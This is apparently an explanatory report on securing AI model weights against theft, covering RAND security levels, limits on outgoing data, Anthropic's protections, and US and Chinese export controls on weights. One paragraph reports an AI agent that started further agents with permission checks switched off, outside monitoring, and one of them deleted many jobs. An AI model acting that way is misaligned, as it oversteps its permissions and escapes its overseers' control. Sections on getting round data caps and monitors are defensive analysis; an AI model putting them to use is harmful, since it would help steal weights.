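By the summer of 2026, open models had narrowed the gap with closed models in hacking ability, but a copy of the best closed model would still have been a real gain for an attacker. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open models had closed the gap and that governments could no longer keep strong hacking abilities in friendly hands. Government tests only partly support this. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model for cyber at its release, but still significantly less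 capable than the strongest closed American models. The next month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reached a similar result for a newer Chinese model.

A lead of a few months can also matter a great deal in cyber operations. Browser developers often publish the code that fixes a flaw before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to learn about the flaw. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker using this method needs an advantage for only days or weeks. An intruder who gets into a network during that time may stay there long after the owner fixes the flaw.

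The Firefox experiment partly weakens the case for secrecy, because anyone can download GLM-5.3. But a stolen frontier model would be most useful for attacks that open models cannot yet manage, and defenders are trying to prepare for those attacks. AISI describes open models' lag behind closed ones as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same abilities without safeguards. If a hostile state steals the weights soon after training, defenders lose most of that time.

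A copy's age matters less when the target doesn't change. A model that can break into a hospital's unpatched computers this year can still do so next year if they remain unpatched, even though much better models may exist by then. An aging copy therefore loses more of its usefulness for a rival that wants to match the frontier than for an attacker with easy targets.

### Chips, know-how and a rival's own research

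Another objection is that governments are protecting the wrong thing. Just Security's August 2026 article *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* argues that export controls can buy time but can no longer determine which country leads in AI. On this view, leadership depends on attracting talented people and persuading the rest of the world to build on your technology. This is a plausible account of leadership but a weaker reply to the security argument, because a state could lose the competition for customers and engineers and still do serious damage with one good copy of the weights.

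Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* puts the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents and its cost at $6.4 billion. The capacity figures imply about 1.2 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2, somewhat below Epoch's earlier projection. A Chinese developer might reasonably prefer ten more sites like Horinger to any stolen copy of a model's weights, because chips can train the next model as well as run the current one.

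But a shortage of chips also makes a copy more valuable, because training needs more chips at once than any other part of the work. On computing capacity alone, Horinger could run about 5,000 separate two-server installations. That is far more than a hacking programme would need, and it might support a useful commercial service. A country with almost no AI chips would gain less, although most governments could find the 16 chips for one installation without much difficulty.

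A copy could also speed up a rival's own research, so it would stay valuable even after other models overtook it. The rival's engineers could continue training from the finished weights instead of repeating the original training run. They could use the model to write code, propose experiments and grade the answers of a model they are building. They could also examine its internal calculations, which a remote customer never sees. Nobody has published a good measurement of how many months this would save. The saving may be modest for a laboratory already close to the frontier and considerable for one short of chips.

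The weights record the result of training but contain little direct evidence of the data, the order of the steps or the hundreds of ideas that failed. An experienced researcher who changes employers may take more of that knowledge with them than the file contains. The June restrictions showed that protecting the weights can endanger this expertise. They applied to foreign nationals working at American laboratories, and Mint points out that global talent helped to build the American lead.

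### Nuclear material, weapon designs and encryption software

Highly enriched uranium, like model weights, is much harder to make than to store. Enrichment takes a large industrial plant, which satellites can photograph, as they can an AI data centre. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb, so its inspectors concentrate on knowing where the material is. They can do this because a kilogram that arrives in one place must have left another. A weights file, however, can be copied without anything going missing from the original. Uranium also stays usable far longer, since uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, whereas a copy's advantage over free models lasts for months.

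A secret weapon design is a closer match, because a thief can copy it without the owner noticing. Just Security says of a missile-guidance drawing that the harm comes from the information, whether it appears in a leaked document or in a chatbot's answer. But a design is useless without skilled people, materials and a workshop. In hacking, the model does much of the skilled work, and the attacker needs little besides computers. The comparison holds better for a biological weapon, because somebody still has to succeed in the laboratory.

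Bomb designs are also easier to lock away than model weights. A government can keep a design in a vault for decades, and a bomb built from a 1945 design would still destroy a city. To earn money from weights, a developer has to load them onto computers that serve customers all day, and it has only a short time to earn back the cost of training before a better model appears.

Encryption software, like a frontier model, was a commercial product with millions of legitimate users and some dangerous ones. Controls on it made less sense once foreigners could get equivalent programs elsewhere, and controls on a particular model's weights also make less sense once an open model catches up. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 rule therefore exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The harms are different, though, because strong encryption could keep the American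 government from reading a foreign user's messages but could not attack anything. Encryption also ran on any home computer, while a frontier model needs at least a server or two, and thousands of them for work on a national scale. A government that has lost control of the weights can therefore still try to limit access to chips.

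## How developers protect weights from theft

The American policy-research organisation RAND (2024) counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In January 2024 the head of Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. Both companies had given copies to outsiders. Developers of closed models now try to avoid this, so a thief who wants one usually has to break in or recruit an insider.

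### Five security levels

The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* defined five security levels (SLs) that much of the field now uses. Lead author Sella Nevo and his colleagues interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in, and sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. Each security level is the protection needed to stop the matching class of attacker and includes every measure from the levels below.

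| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, ordinary cloud security |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, managed encryption keys, a record of every copy |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
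| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The same intelligence agency can appear in either of the last two rows, depending on how badly it wants the weights. The leading agencies can carry out more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year, but they reserve their best people and tools for a handful of targets. They have often already paid for those tools, including knowledge of software flaws that nobody else has found, so one more attack costs them little.

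In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet reach SL5. It also thought off-the-shelf products could not protect any internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Its experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top two levels, so the upper levels are informed guesses about what would work. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others doubted any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation.

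*SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out a first version of the Security Level 5 (SL5) requirements for data centres. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes an American national programme to reach that level, covering hardware, software, staff and buildings.

### Guarding the file

Developers encrypt stored weights and keep the keys in a separate system, so a stolen disk is useless by itself. This encryption at rest doesn't protect the weights while the model is running, because the server has to decrypt them to run it. An attacker who controls a running server may be able to read the weights from memory. Confidential computing, which RAND includes from SL4 upwards, is meant to prevent this.

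Developers also harden the servers by removing unneeded software, installing security updates quickly and allowing only approved programs to run. Every program that can reach the weights is a possible way in for an attacker, and a security team can check ten programs much more thoroughly than a thousand.

Most employees who work with a model never need the weights file itself. A researcher can send prompts or start a fine-tuning job through an interface that returns only the results. RAND recommends such interfaces from SL3 upwards, partly because its experts could not agree on how many people should have authorised access. Some insisted on a limit in the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable. However, a speaker in *Security*, a talk on data-centre security published by the research group FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops.

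Under two-person approval, an employee who wants access to the weights needs a colleague to agree. A dishonest employee then has to find an accomplice, steal a colleague's credentials or hope that the colleague approves requests without reading them. Screening and monitoring staff is meant to catch people who have been bribed, blackmailed or sent to apply for the job. At SL4, RAND adds occasional tests of employees' integrity.

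Developers now have to watch AI agents too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is (2026), describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start more agents with permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many jobs. Anthropic's monitoring covered none of the agents, so the company learned of the problem when it noticed the missing jobs. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake, and the blog mentions no access to weights. But an agent with that much freedom has some of the same opportunities as a human insider, and Anthropic's monitoring still doesn't cover all use of sensitive clusters.

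Weights are at least a definite thing to guard. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* contrasts them with a developer's know-how, which is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and which an employee can sometimes reveal in a short conversation.

### Limits on outgoing data

A model's answers are much smaller than its weights, so a developer can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights and still deliver the answers. A 1.05-terabyte file of weights takes about 14 minutes to send at 10 gigabits a second, but nearly 10 days at 10 megabits a second. The longer transfer gives the security team a fair chance of noticing the theft.

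For text alone, the cap could in principle be much lower. If two servers together produce 5,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes a token, their answers come to 160 kilobits a second. With a cap at that rate, stealing the file through those two servers would take about 20 months, and free models would probably have overtaken the stolen model by then. A real service needs a higher cap, for images and technical logs among other things, but its customers still need far less bandwidth than a thief would.

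A thief doesn't need the weights at full precision and can compress them. Rounding each weight to half a byte cuts the nearly 10 days to about five. The Mistral model that leaked in 2024 was a version compressed by rounding.

A slow leak is harder to deal with. A thief using just 1 percent of a 10-gigabit connection can copy the whole file in about 23 hours, and ordinary traffic may well vary by more than that from one minute to the next. At one megabit a second the theft takes 97 days, and the copy could still be worth having by then. The thief can also take a different piece from each of many machines. Copying the file from one two-server installation limited to 160 kilobits a second takes 20 months, but a thief who controls 100 such installations needs only six days.

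Capping the whole company's output instead would not prevent theft from a large service, because the service sends too much legitimate data. At the rates assumed here, answers for a million simultaneous users add up to 1.6 gigabits a second, enough to carry the weights out in an hour and a half. So a cap mainly delays theft, and someone has to watch for unusual traffic in the meantime.

The developer also needs exceptions to its own cap on network traffic. Sending a new model to a data centre at 10 megabits a second would take nearly 10 days, so the central store needs a faster route, which some people must be able to open. The cap also doesn't stop anyone from physically removing a drive that holds the weights.

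RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some called them an extremely useful defence that would hardly affect legitimate work, and others called them ineffective and very disruptive. Both sides could be right about different machines. A server that only answers customers' questions has little need to send out a terabyte, while engineers on a research cluster may move files of that size every day.

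### Which attackers Anthropic claims to withstand

Anthropic calls its current protections ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). According to ai.rud.is, the August report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights, a list of permitted programs, hardware security keys and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. They are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Anthropic does not include sophisticated insiders or state attackers who combine previously unknown flaws among these threats, and says no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers. Anthropic has an interest in making this claim, but it is consistent with what RAND found two years earlier.

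These protections aim at roughly SL3, or slightly less against insiders. They don't cover theft by hostile states, which is what governments worry about most. A licence rule can stop a developer from selling its weights to a hostile state, but the state can still try to steal them, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the attempt would fail.

According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the only insiders the ASL-3 standard did not originally aim to stop were highly sophisticated ones working under a state's control. In May 2025 Anthropic widened this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft. It also argued that few employees could steal a model. The argument is reasonable for amateurs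 making biological weapons but works less well for hacking, where one intelligence service with one copy could do a lot of damage.

The same policy recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry for more dangerous models, including those that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons and those that can automate AI research. Anthropic doesn't promise to reach SL4 unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers stopped to improve their protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. For models that reach the weapons threshold, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and apply them to more uses.

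Outsiders can check little of this. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. Some secrecy is justified because a published list of weaknesses would help thieves, and RAND's SL4 measures include keeping details of the security system confidential. A reviewer bound by confidentiality could examine those details without making them public. Anthropic requires a full outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a public or private review of all or part of any risk report. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside review, but that review covers whether the company followed its procedures.

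In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers an earlier risk report, the testing organisation METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. The review did not cover weight security. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses, as ai.rud.is reports. Since outside reviewers evidently do find problems, it is a pity that nobody has published a comparable review of how Anthropic stores its weights.

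### What governments require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a description of how they protect unreleased weights. The law counts a theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed counting any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights. This stricter definition makes more sense for weights, because the harm may come months after the theft and be hard to trace back to it.

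The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who accept the code's safety chapter have to name the attackers that their security is meant to stop, including outsiders who don't work for a state and insiders, and protect the weights until they publish or securely delete them. The code exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. The American rule on weights from January 2025, which was not enforced, also included security conditions.

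### More sites and more customers

Each data centre that runs a model needs a copy of the weights, and each has its own guards, technicians, network equipment and suppliers. RAND lists extra, less secure copies as a separate theft risk, since a thief can avoid a well-protected site and attack a weaker one. As an illustration, if each site had a 1 percent chance of a successful theft in a year, and the chances were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be about 10 percent with ten sites and 26 percent with thirty. Real sites share software and administrators, so one flaw may expose all of them at once, and a new site may be much easier to attack than the average one.

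According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic said in its August report that it expects protecting weights to get harder, partly because new computing sites are at providers with uneven security, and partly because closing other routes to a model's abilities makes theft more attractive. In October Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of the machines themselves, because it is building more sites of its own.

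Using a large cloud company avoids some of these problems, because the company already has experienced guards and engineers. But it also means entrusting the weights to another company with its own interests. The forum essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that Anthropic promises protection against corporate espionage teams, and argues that these must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Amazon keeps copies of Anthropic's models on machines that Anthropic cannot access. There is no evidence that Amazon has abused this, but Anthropic has to rely on Amazon's internal controls as well as its own.

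RAND warns that weights held abroad are much harder to protect if the host country's intelligence services use state power against targets on their own soil. RAND otherwise assumes a foreign service working in secret, whereas a host government could openly send police to the site.

Restricting who may use a model does little to protect its weights from theft. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only, but the public Fable 5 has identical weights and stronger filters around them, according to ai.rud.is. Every server that runs Fable 5 therefore also holds the weights of the restricted model, and someone who stole them could run the model without the filters.

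Weights are safest on a machine with no outside connection, but customers cannot reach such a machine over the internet. Even at SL5, RAND exempts the copies that serve customers from this isolation and calls for more research on how to protect them. A compromise is to let the machines that hold the weights exchange only prompts and answers with the outside.

Anthropic has been trying out isolation. In May 2026, according to its *Previous goals*, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments, without matching physical security, to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity. It said it planned to run some inference in isolated environments soon. Isolation also makes faults harder to fix. Under SL5 rules, an engineer could not plug an outside device into the isolated network to repair a critical failure,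 even if customers had lost service.

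## Licence rules for copies of weights in the United States and China

Licence rules cover copies of a model's weights that the developer is willing to hand over, whether to a customer, a partner or its own data centre abroad, while security measures are meant to stop people from taking the weights without the developer's consent. The American rule of January 2025 selected models by training compute, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The Chinese draft of October 2026 includes the same threshold and two other tests.

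### ECCN 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was mostly about chips, but it also created ECCN 4E091, the category for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The category covered a model's "parameters", meaning any values learned during training, if training the model took 10²⁶ or more operations. This total included fine-tuning and any other later training, but not collecting and preparing the training data.

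One hundred thousand NVIDIA H200 chips, running at 40 percent of their peak speed, take about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. BIS chose this threshold partly because weaker models were already stored worldwide and foreign developers also offered them, so controlling them would have achieved little. Government experts also expected models above the threshold to make it significantly easier to do things that threaten national security.

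Published weights were exempt, no matter how much training they had needed. BIS knew of no open model above the threshold at the time and judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also saw benefits in open models, because small research groups could study their safety and small companies could build specialised products such as translation software. BIS concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and said the government would keep watching.

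BIS also exempted closed models that offered no advantage over open ones. Note 2 to the category excluded any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. In effect, the threshold for a closed model was 10²⁶ operations or this number, whichever was higher.

Note 2 compares operations rather than test scores, although BIS described it as an exclusion for "less powerful" models. A developer that used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model might therefore need a licence even if the model performed worse than a free one. The number of operations needed also depends on who does the training. If an efficient laboratory publishes a strong model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a less efficient laboratory would need 10²⁶ to match it, either figure could be the one used in the comparison. BIS planned to publish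 guidance, and exporters could also rely on a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to classify the model.

Companies often take a published model, train it further and keep the result to themselves. Note 1 allowed this without a licence if the extra training used no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the benchmark-based number in Note 2, whichever was higher. The 25 percent was therefore a share of the training compute needed to match the best published model, not of the compute used to train the model the company started from.

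### Two worked examples

Training a model takes six operations per parameter per token, by a common approximation. Processing the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each.

Suppose an American developer trains a closed model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

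The new model is over the threshold and its developer has not published the weights, so whether it needs a licence depends on how good the open models are. ECCN 4E091 covers it if matching the best open model would take 9 × 10²⁵ operations, but Note 2 excludes it if matching that model would take 1.5 × 10²⁶. This figure is based on benchmarks, and a change in it could add or remove the licence requirement even if the developer's model stays the same.

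For a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, the calculation should include only the active ones. If Mistral had trained Mistral Large 3, which has 41 billion active parameters, on 40 trillion tokens, the total would have been about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold. Counting all 675 billion parameters by mistake would give 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the threshold.

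The fine-tuning allowance matters when a company builds on someone else's published model. Suppose the best published model has 500 billion parameters, all active, and its developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens, or 9 × 10²⁵ operations. Suppose also that matching it would take anyone else the same amount. A second company continues the training on another 10 trillion tokens and keeps the new weights closed. The extra training comes to:

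6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁵ operations

The total is again 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The company may use up to a quarter of 9 × 10²⁵, or 2.25 × 10²⁵, because that is higher than the fixed allowance of 2 × 10²⁵. It has exceeded this limit, so the new weights fall under ECCN 4E091. If it had stopped at 7 trillion tokens, it would have used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and would not have needed a licence to export the result, even though the total would still have been above 10²⁶, at 1.11 × 10²⁶.

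The company could also avoid the licence requirement by publishing the new weights. The next company to build on them would then apparently start with a full training allowance, because Note 1 counted only the training added to published weights.

### Who could receive a copy

The rule required a licence to send controlled weights to any country, including allies. BIS created a licence exception for companies headquartered in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan. A company's ultimate parent also had to be headquartered in one of these places.

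| Recipient of a controlled copy | Position under the rule |
|---|---|
| A French company's data centre in France | Exception available if storage met the security conditions |
| An American company's data centre in India | Exception available if storage met the security conditions |
| An American company's data centre in China | Licence needed; exception not available |
| An Indian bank in Mumbai | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |
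| The same Indian bank's branch in London | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |

The presumption of denial applied to end users with their headquarters or ultimate parent outside the listed places, according to the regulation's text as reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. In one passage, BIS described the presumption more broadly, writing that it would apply it to every application.

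BIS defended this strictness by pointing out that a single lost copy could permanently give a terrorist organisation the model's full abilities. Requiring a licence even for low-risk destinations let BIS attach conditions to transfers it expected to allow.

The rule treated foreign staff fairly generously. It waived the licence requirement for deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the listed places. An Indian engineer with a permanent job at OpenAI could therefore have worked with controlled weights without a licence. A visiting researcher or short-term contractor might not have qualified. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, by contrast, applied to foreign nationals working at American laboratories.

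### Weights trained outside the United States

BIS also claimed jurisdiction over weights that a foreign company trained abroad, if the company used chips or servers subject to American export control. It did this through a new foreign direct product rule that treated the data centre as a factory and the chips and servers as the factory's "major components".

Suppose a French company had trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on NVIDIA chips near Paris. Using those chips would normally have made the weights subject to the EAR. The company could have sent a copy to its own data centre in Germany under the licence exception if the storage was secure enough. To sell a copy to a bank in Brazil, it would have needed a US licence, with a presumption of denial, even though neither company was American and the weights had never been in the United States.

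Fine-tuning the model on uncontrolled chips or rounding its weights to fewer digits would not have exempted the company, because BIS specified that the rule still covered foreign-made weights after such changes. A developer could have avoided the rule by doing all its training on chips outside American jurisdiction, but BIS thought that training at this scale was impossible without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers relied on chips made with American technology.

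BIS also considered it a red flag if an American cloud provider rented out machines to train a controlled model for a company whose parent was outside the listed places. The finished weights might go to the foreign parent without a licence, and the provider might be liable for helping. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model.

### Security conditions for storage

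To use the licence exception, an exporter had to make sure that the weights would be stored in a facility that met requirements for the building and its computers, the handling of the weights, and the staff. AGORA gives the details.

The data centre had to meet security standards consistent with FedRAMP High, the American government's strictest ordinary standard for cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. Its core server areas could not have windows, and it needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

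The weights had to be on dedicated devices that no other organisation used. The operator had to work out how fast each interface to the weights needed to send data, then monitor the flow and cap it at that rate. An interface fast enough to leak the weights within six months could give access only through a narrow API, such as one for inference or fine-tuning.

Copying a 1.05-terabyte file over six months takes a transfer rate of about 530 kilobits a second. But BIS set the six-month test for each interface separately, so a thief could still have combined slow transfers from many machines.

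The operator also had to vet everyone with access to the data centre or its systems and run an insider-threat programme. It was supposed to refuse unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a country under an American arms embargo. People who had worked for companies from those countries needed extra checks.

These conditions resemble some of RAND's recommendations, such as limits on outgoing data. They would probably not have stopped a top-priority operation by a leading intelligence service, but they would have given American officials a common minimum standard for weights that developers store abroad, which officials now lack.

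### How the American rule ended

The rule formally took effect on 13 January 2025. BIS gave exporters until 15 May to comply with most of it, and until January 2026 to meet the storage conditions. In May 2025 it announced that its officers were not to enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS also promised to rescind the rule formally and issue a replacement. The weights control therefore has no enforcement record to show whether it would have worked.

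The promised rescission took another 18 months. ECCN 4E091 remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, although some commentators date its repeal to May 2025. Morrison Foerster writes in its alert on the November rule that it was unclear during this period whether parts of the AI Diffusion Rule were still valid, especially those that repeated earlier BIS guidance. Articles published before 19 November 2026 that describe the category as still in the regulations are now out of date.

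BIS removed the category in a rule mainly about remote use of advanced chips. The repeal got little attention, and BIS did not mention weights when it announced the rule. Because this is an interim final rule, BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change what it removes.

The foreign direct product rule for weights no longer has any practical effect, because it applied only to foreign-made items specified in ECCN 4E091, and nothing can now meet that description. Morrison Foerster names two provisions that are still in force, a licence exception for chip manufacturers and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. A French company's weights no longer come under a special American licence rule if they were trained on certain chips, although the chips themselves still may.

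An American developer that wants to sell a copy of a closed model abroad no longer has to check whether its weights fall under an export-control category for advanced models. BIS's general controls on dangerous end uses and blacklisted recipients presumably still apply. BIS can also send a developer an is-informed letter, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026. A developer cannot plan for such a letter before receiving it, as it could for a published threshold.

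### Weights trained on chips sold to China

A narrower American condition on weights dates from January 2026, when BIS agreed to consider some sales of NVIDIA's H200 and similar chips to China and Macau case by case. To get that review, the exporter has to certify several things about the buyer, one of which concerns buyers that rent out computing power or have customers that do.

The exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will transfer weights trained on the chips without permission from BIS or to an end user not named on the licence. It must also verify that they will not give military, intelligence or blacklisted users remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. Without this certification, BIS goes back to presuming that it will deny the licence.

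Suppose a Chinese cloud company buys H200s and rents them to a start-up, which trains a small model for reading medical scans. If the start-up then sells a copy of the model to a hospital that the licence does not name, the sale appears to break the condition. The model's size does not matter, because BIS set no compute threshold here. This condition does not cover a Chinese laboratory that buys H200s solely for its own use, even if it trains a frontier model on them.

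BIS included no exception for publication either. Putting weights on a public website transfers them to many people who are not named in any licence, so a start-up that releases an open model trained on rented H200s might be in breach. BIS may not have intended this, since its regulations generally do not cover published information. The exporter would also struggle to know what a customer's customer did with a file months after the chips arrived.

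This condition rests on a promise that the exporter obtains before the sale. It does not refer to ECCN 4E091, so it does not depend on that category. BIS can encourage compliance with the prospect of more chips, but has much less power over a buyer that already has all the chips it wants.

### China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions to the country's catalogue of export-controlled technologies. According to ChinaTalk, 14 are prohibitions (codes beginning with J) and 26 are restrictions (codes beginning with X). Advanced model weights are in the restricted group, so an exporter could apply for a licence. The entries were still proposals when the comment period ended on 15 November.

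In recent years, China has used the catalogue mostly for fields where it dominates world production, such as rare-earth processing and the manufacture of magnets and battery materials. It does not dominate AI in the same way. ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property, though it notes that President Xi Jinping treats intellectual property as a matter of national security.

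The draft would cover the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its abilities are at a "global leading level", which means a place in the world's top ten in public evaluations

The compute test would not currently cover any released Chinese model. As of 20 October, outside estimates put the largest training runs for these models at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold. Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips than American developers, and they tend to build large models that use only a small part of their parameters for each token, which keeps the total compute down.

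The parameter test suits such models better. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The last one's name indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. By the six-operations approximation, its developer would have had to train it on about 175 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as in the worked example above, to reach 10²⁶ operations. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai had no models above 2 trillion parameters in October, but all had models near or above one trillion and may well exceed 2 trillion with their next releases.

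A developer can also stay below the parameter threshold on purpose, for example by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters and training it for longer. The ranking test might still catch such a model, since it includes overall performance, specialised abilities, safety, training efficiency and worldwide usage. But the draft does not name an official ranking, and existing rankings often differ. Because the test counts usage, it could also bring a cheap, popular model of modest ability under control.

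A model could also fall from tenth to eleventh in a ranking because a rival released a better one. The Chinese ministries would need to decide which day's ranking counts, and whether a licence requirement ends when a model drops out of the top ten.

### Registration and what counts as a Chinese export

The interim registration duty applies to exports of all 40 technologies, including those already under way at the time of the announcement. If a Chinese company had agreed in September to deliver model checkpoints to a foreign partner over six months, it would have had to register the remaining deliveries. ChinaTalk found no earlier catalogue revision with a similar interim system. In its view, the government is collecting information before deciding what to license.

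The duty covers passing control of a technology to a foreign entity, as well as transfers of ownership and licences. This provision seems to respond to Meta's attempt to buy Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. Manus had moved from China to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, and the Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. ChinaTalk reads the provision to mean that a similar deal would now require a licence on export-control grounds, and that a company could not avoid this by moving its headquarters.

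Exporters also have to describe exports made without a contract. These could include sharing code within a corporate group or publishing a model, but for now each company has to judge for itself what to report. The ministry has said that the restriction does not cover technology already public through open weights or in the literature, so developers with a large unreleased model have a reason to publish it before the rules become final.

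### How the two approaches compare

| | American rule (ECCN 4E091) | Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In the regulations from January 2025 to November 2026; never enforced | Proposed in October 2026; registration already in force |
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations, or the number needed to match the best published model if higher | 10²⁶ operations, 2 trillion parameters or a world top-ten ranking |
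| Object | Trained parameters | Weights, key checkpoints, source code, architecture, and methods for training and inference |
| Reach | Weights in or from the United States, and weights trained abroad on chips subject to the EAR | Chinese technology that passes to a foreign owner, licensee or controller |
| Publication | Exempt, even for a new model above the threshold | Exempt if already public; unclear for a new release |

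BIS left architecture and supporting code out of ECCN 4E091 because a rival can often find them in published work or reconstruct them. The Chinese ministries were dealing with developers that mostly publish their weights but keep their training code, data and data-preparation methods secret. A control on weights alone would have protected little of what these developers still keep secret, so it makes sense for the Chinese draft to cover training methods as well.

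Under the American rules, a developer would have needed a licence to sell one closely guarded copy of a controlled model to a bank in Mumbai, and would probably have been refused, but it could have put the same file on a public website without one. BIS's practical defence of this odd result was that no developer had published a model that powerful and the most advanced developers were not releasing their weights. The rule relied on those developers' commercial interest in keeping their weights private.

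The American rule would have affected other countries' companies more than China's draft would. A French or Japanese developer with NVIDIA chips would have had to follow it, even without American customers. China has less power over foreign companies because it has no comparable control over the chips used for training elsewhere. Its draft mainly affects companies that develop technology in China and later want to sell or license it, or to move.

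### The case for and against a compute threshold

Governments that control the export of weights need a way to tell frontier models from ordinary ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security points out that developers of advanced models set a compute budget before training, so with a compute threshold they can tell at that stage whether they will need a licence. They learn a model's benchmark scores only after they have paid to train it.

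Compute is also hard to hide at this scale, because a company that uses 100,000 chips for a month needs a large data centre, a lot of electricity and usually several suppliers who know about it. Small developers, universities and most companies that use AI never come near the threshold, so they can ignore the rule. Several governments have also chosen the same threshold. The Biden administration used 10²⁶ in a 2023 executive order, California uses it in SB 53, and the Chinese ministry says it consulted international practice for its draft.

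The best argument for compute is that it predicts performance. BIS called it a "reasonable proxy" and cited a general consensus that more compute improves performance when the architecture stays the same. That condition matters because developers keep improving their architectures and training methods. BIS acknowledged that secret improvements let the developers of closed models get more out of the same compute.

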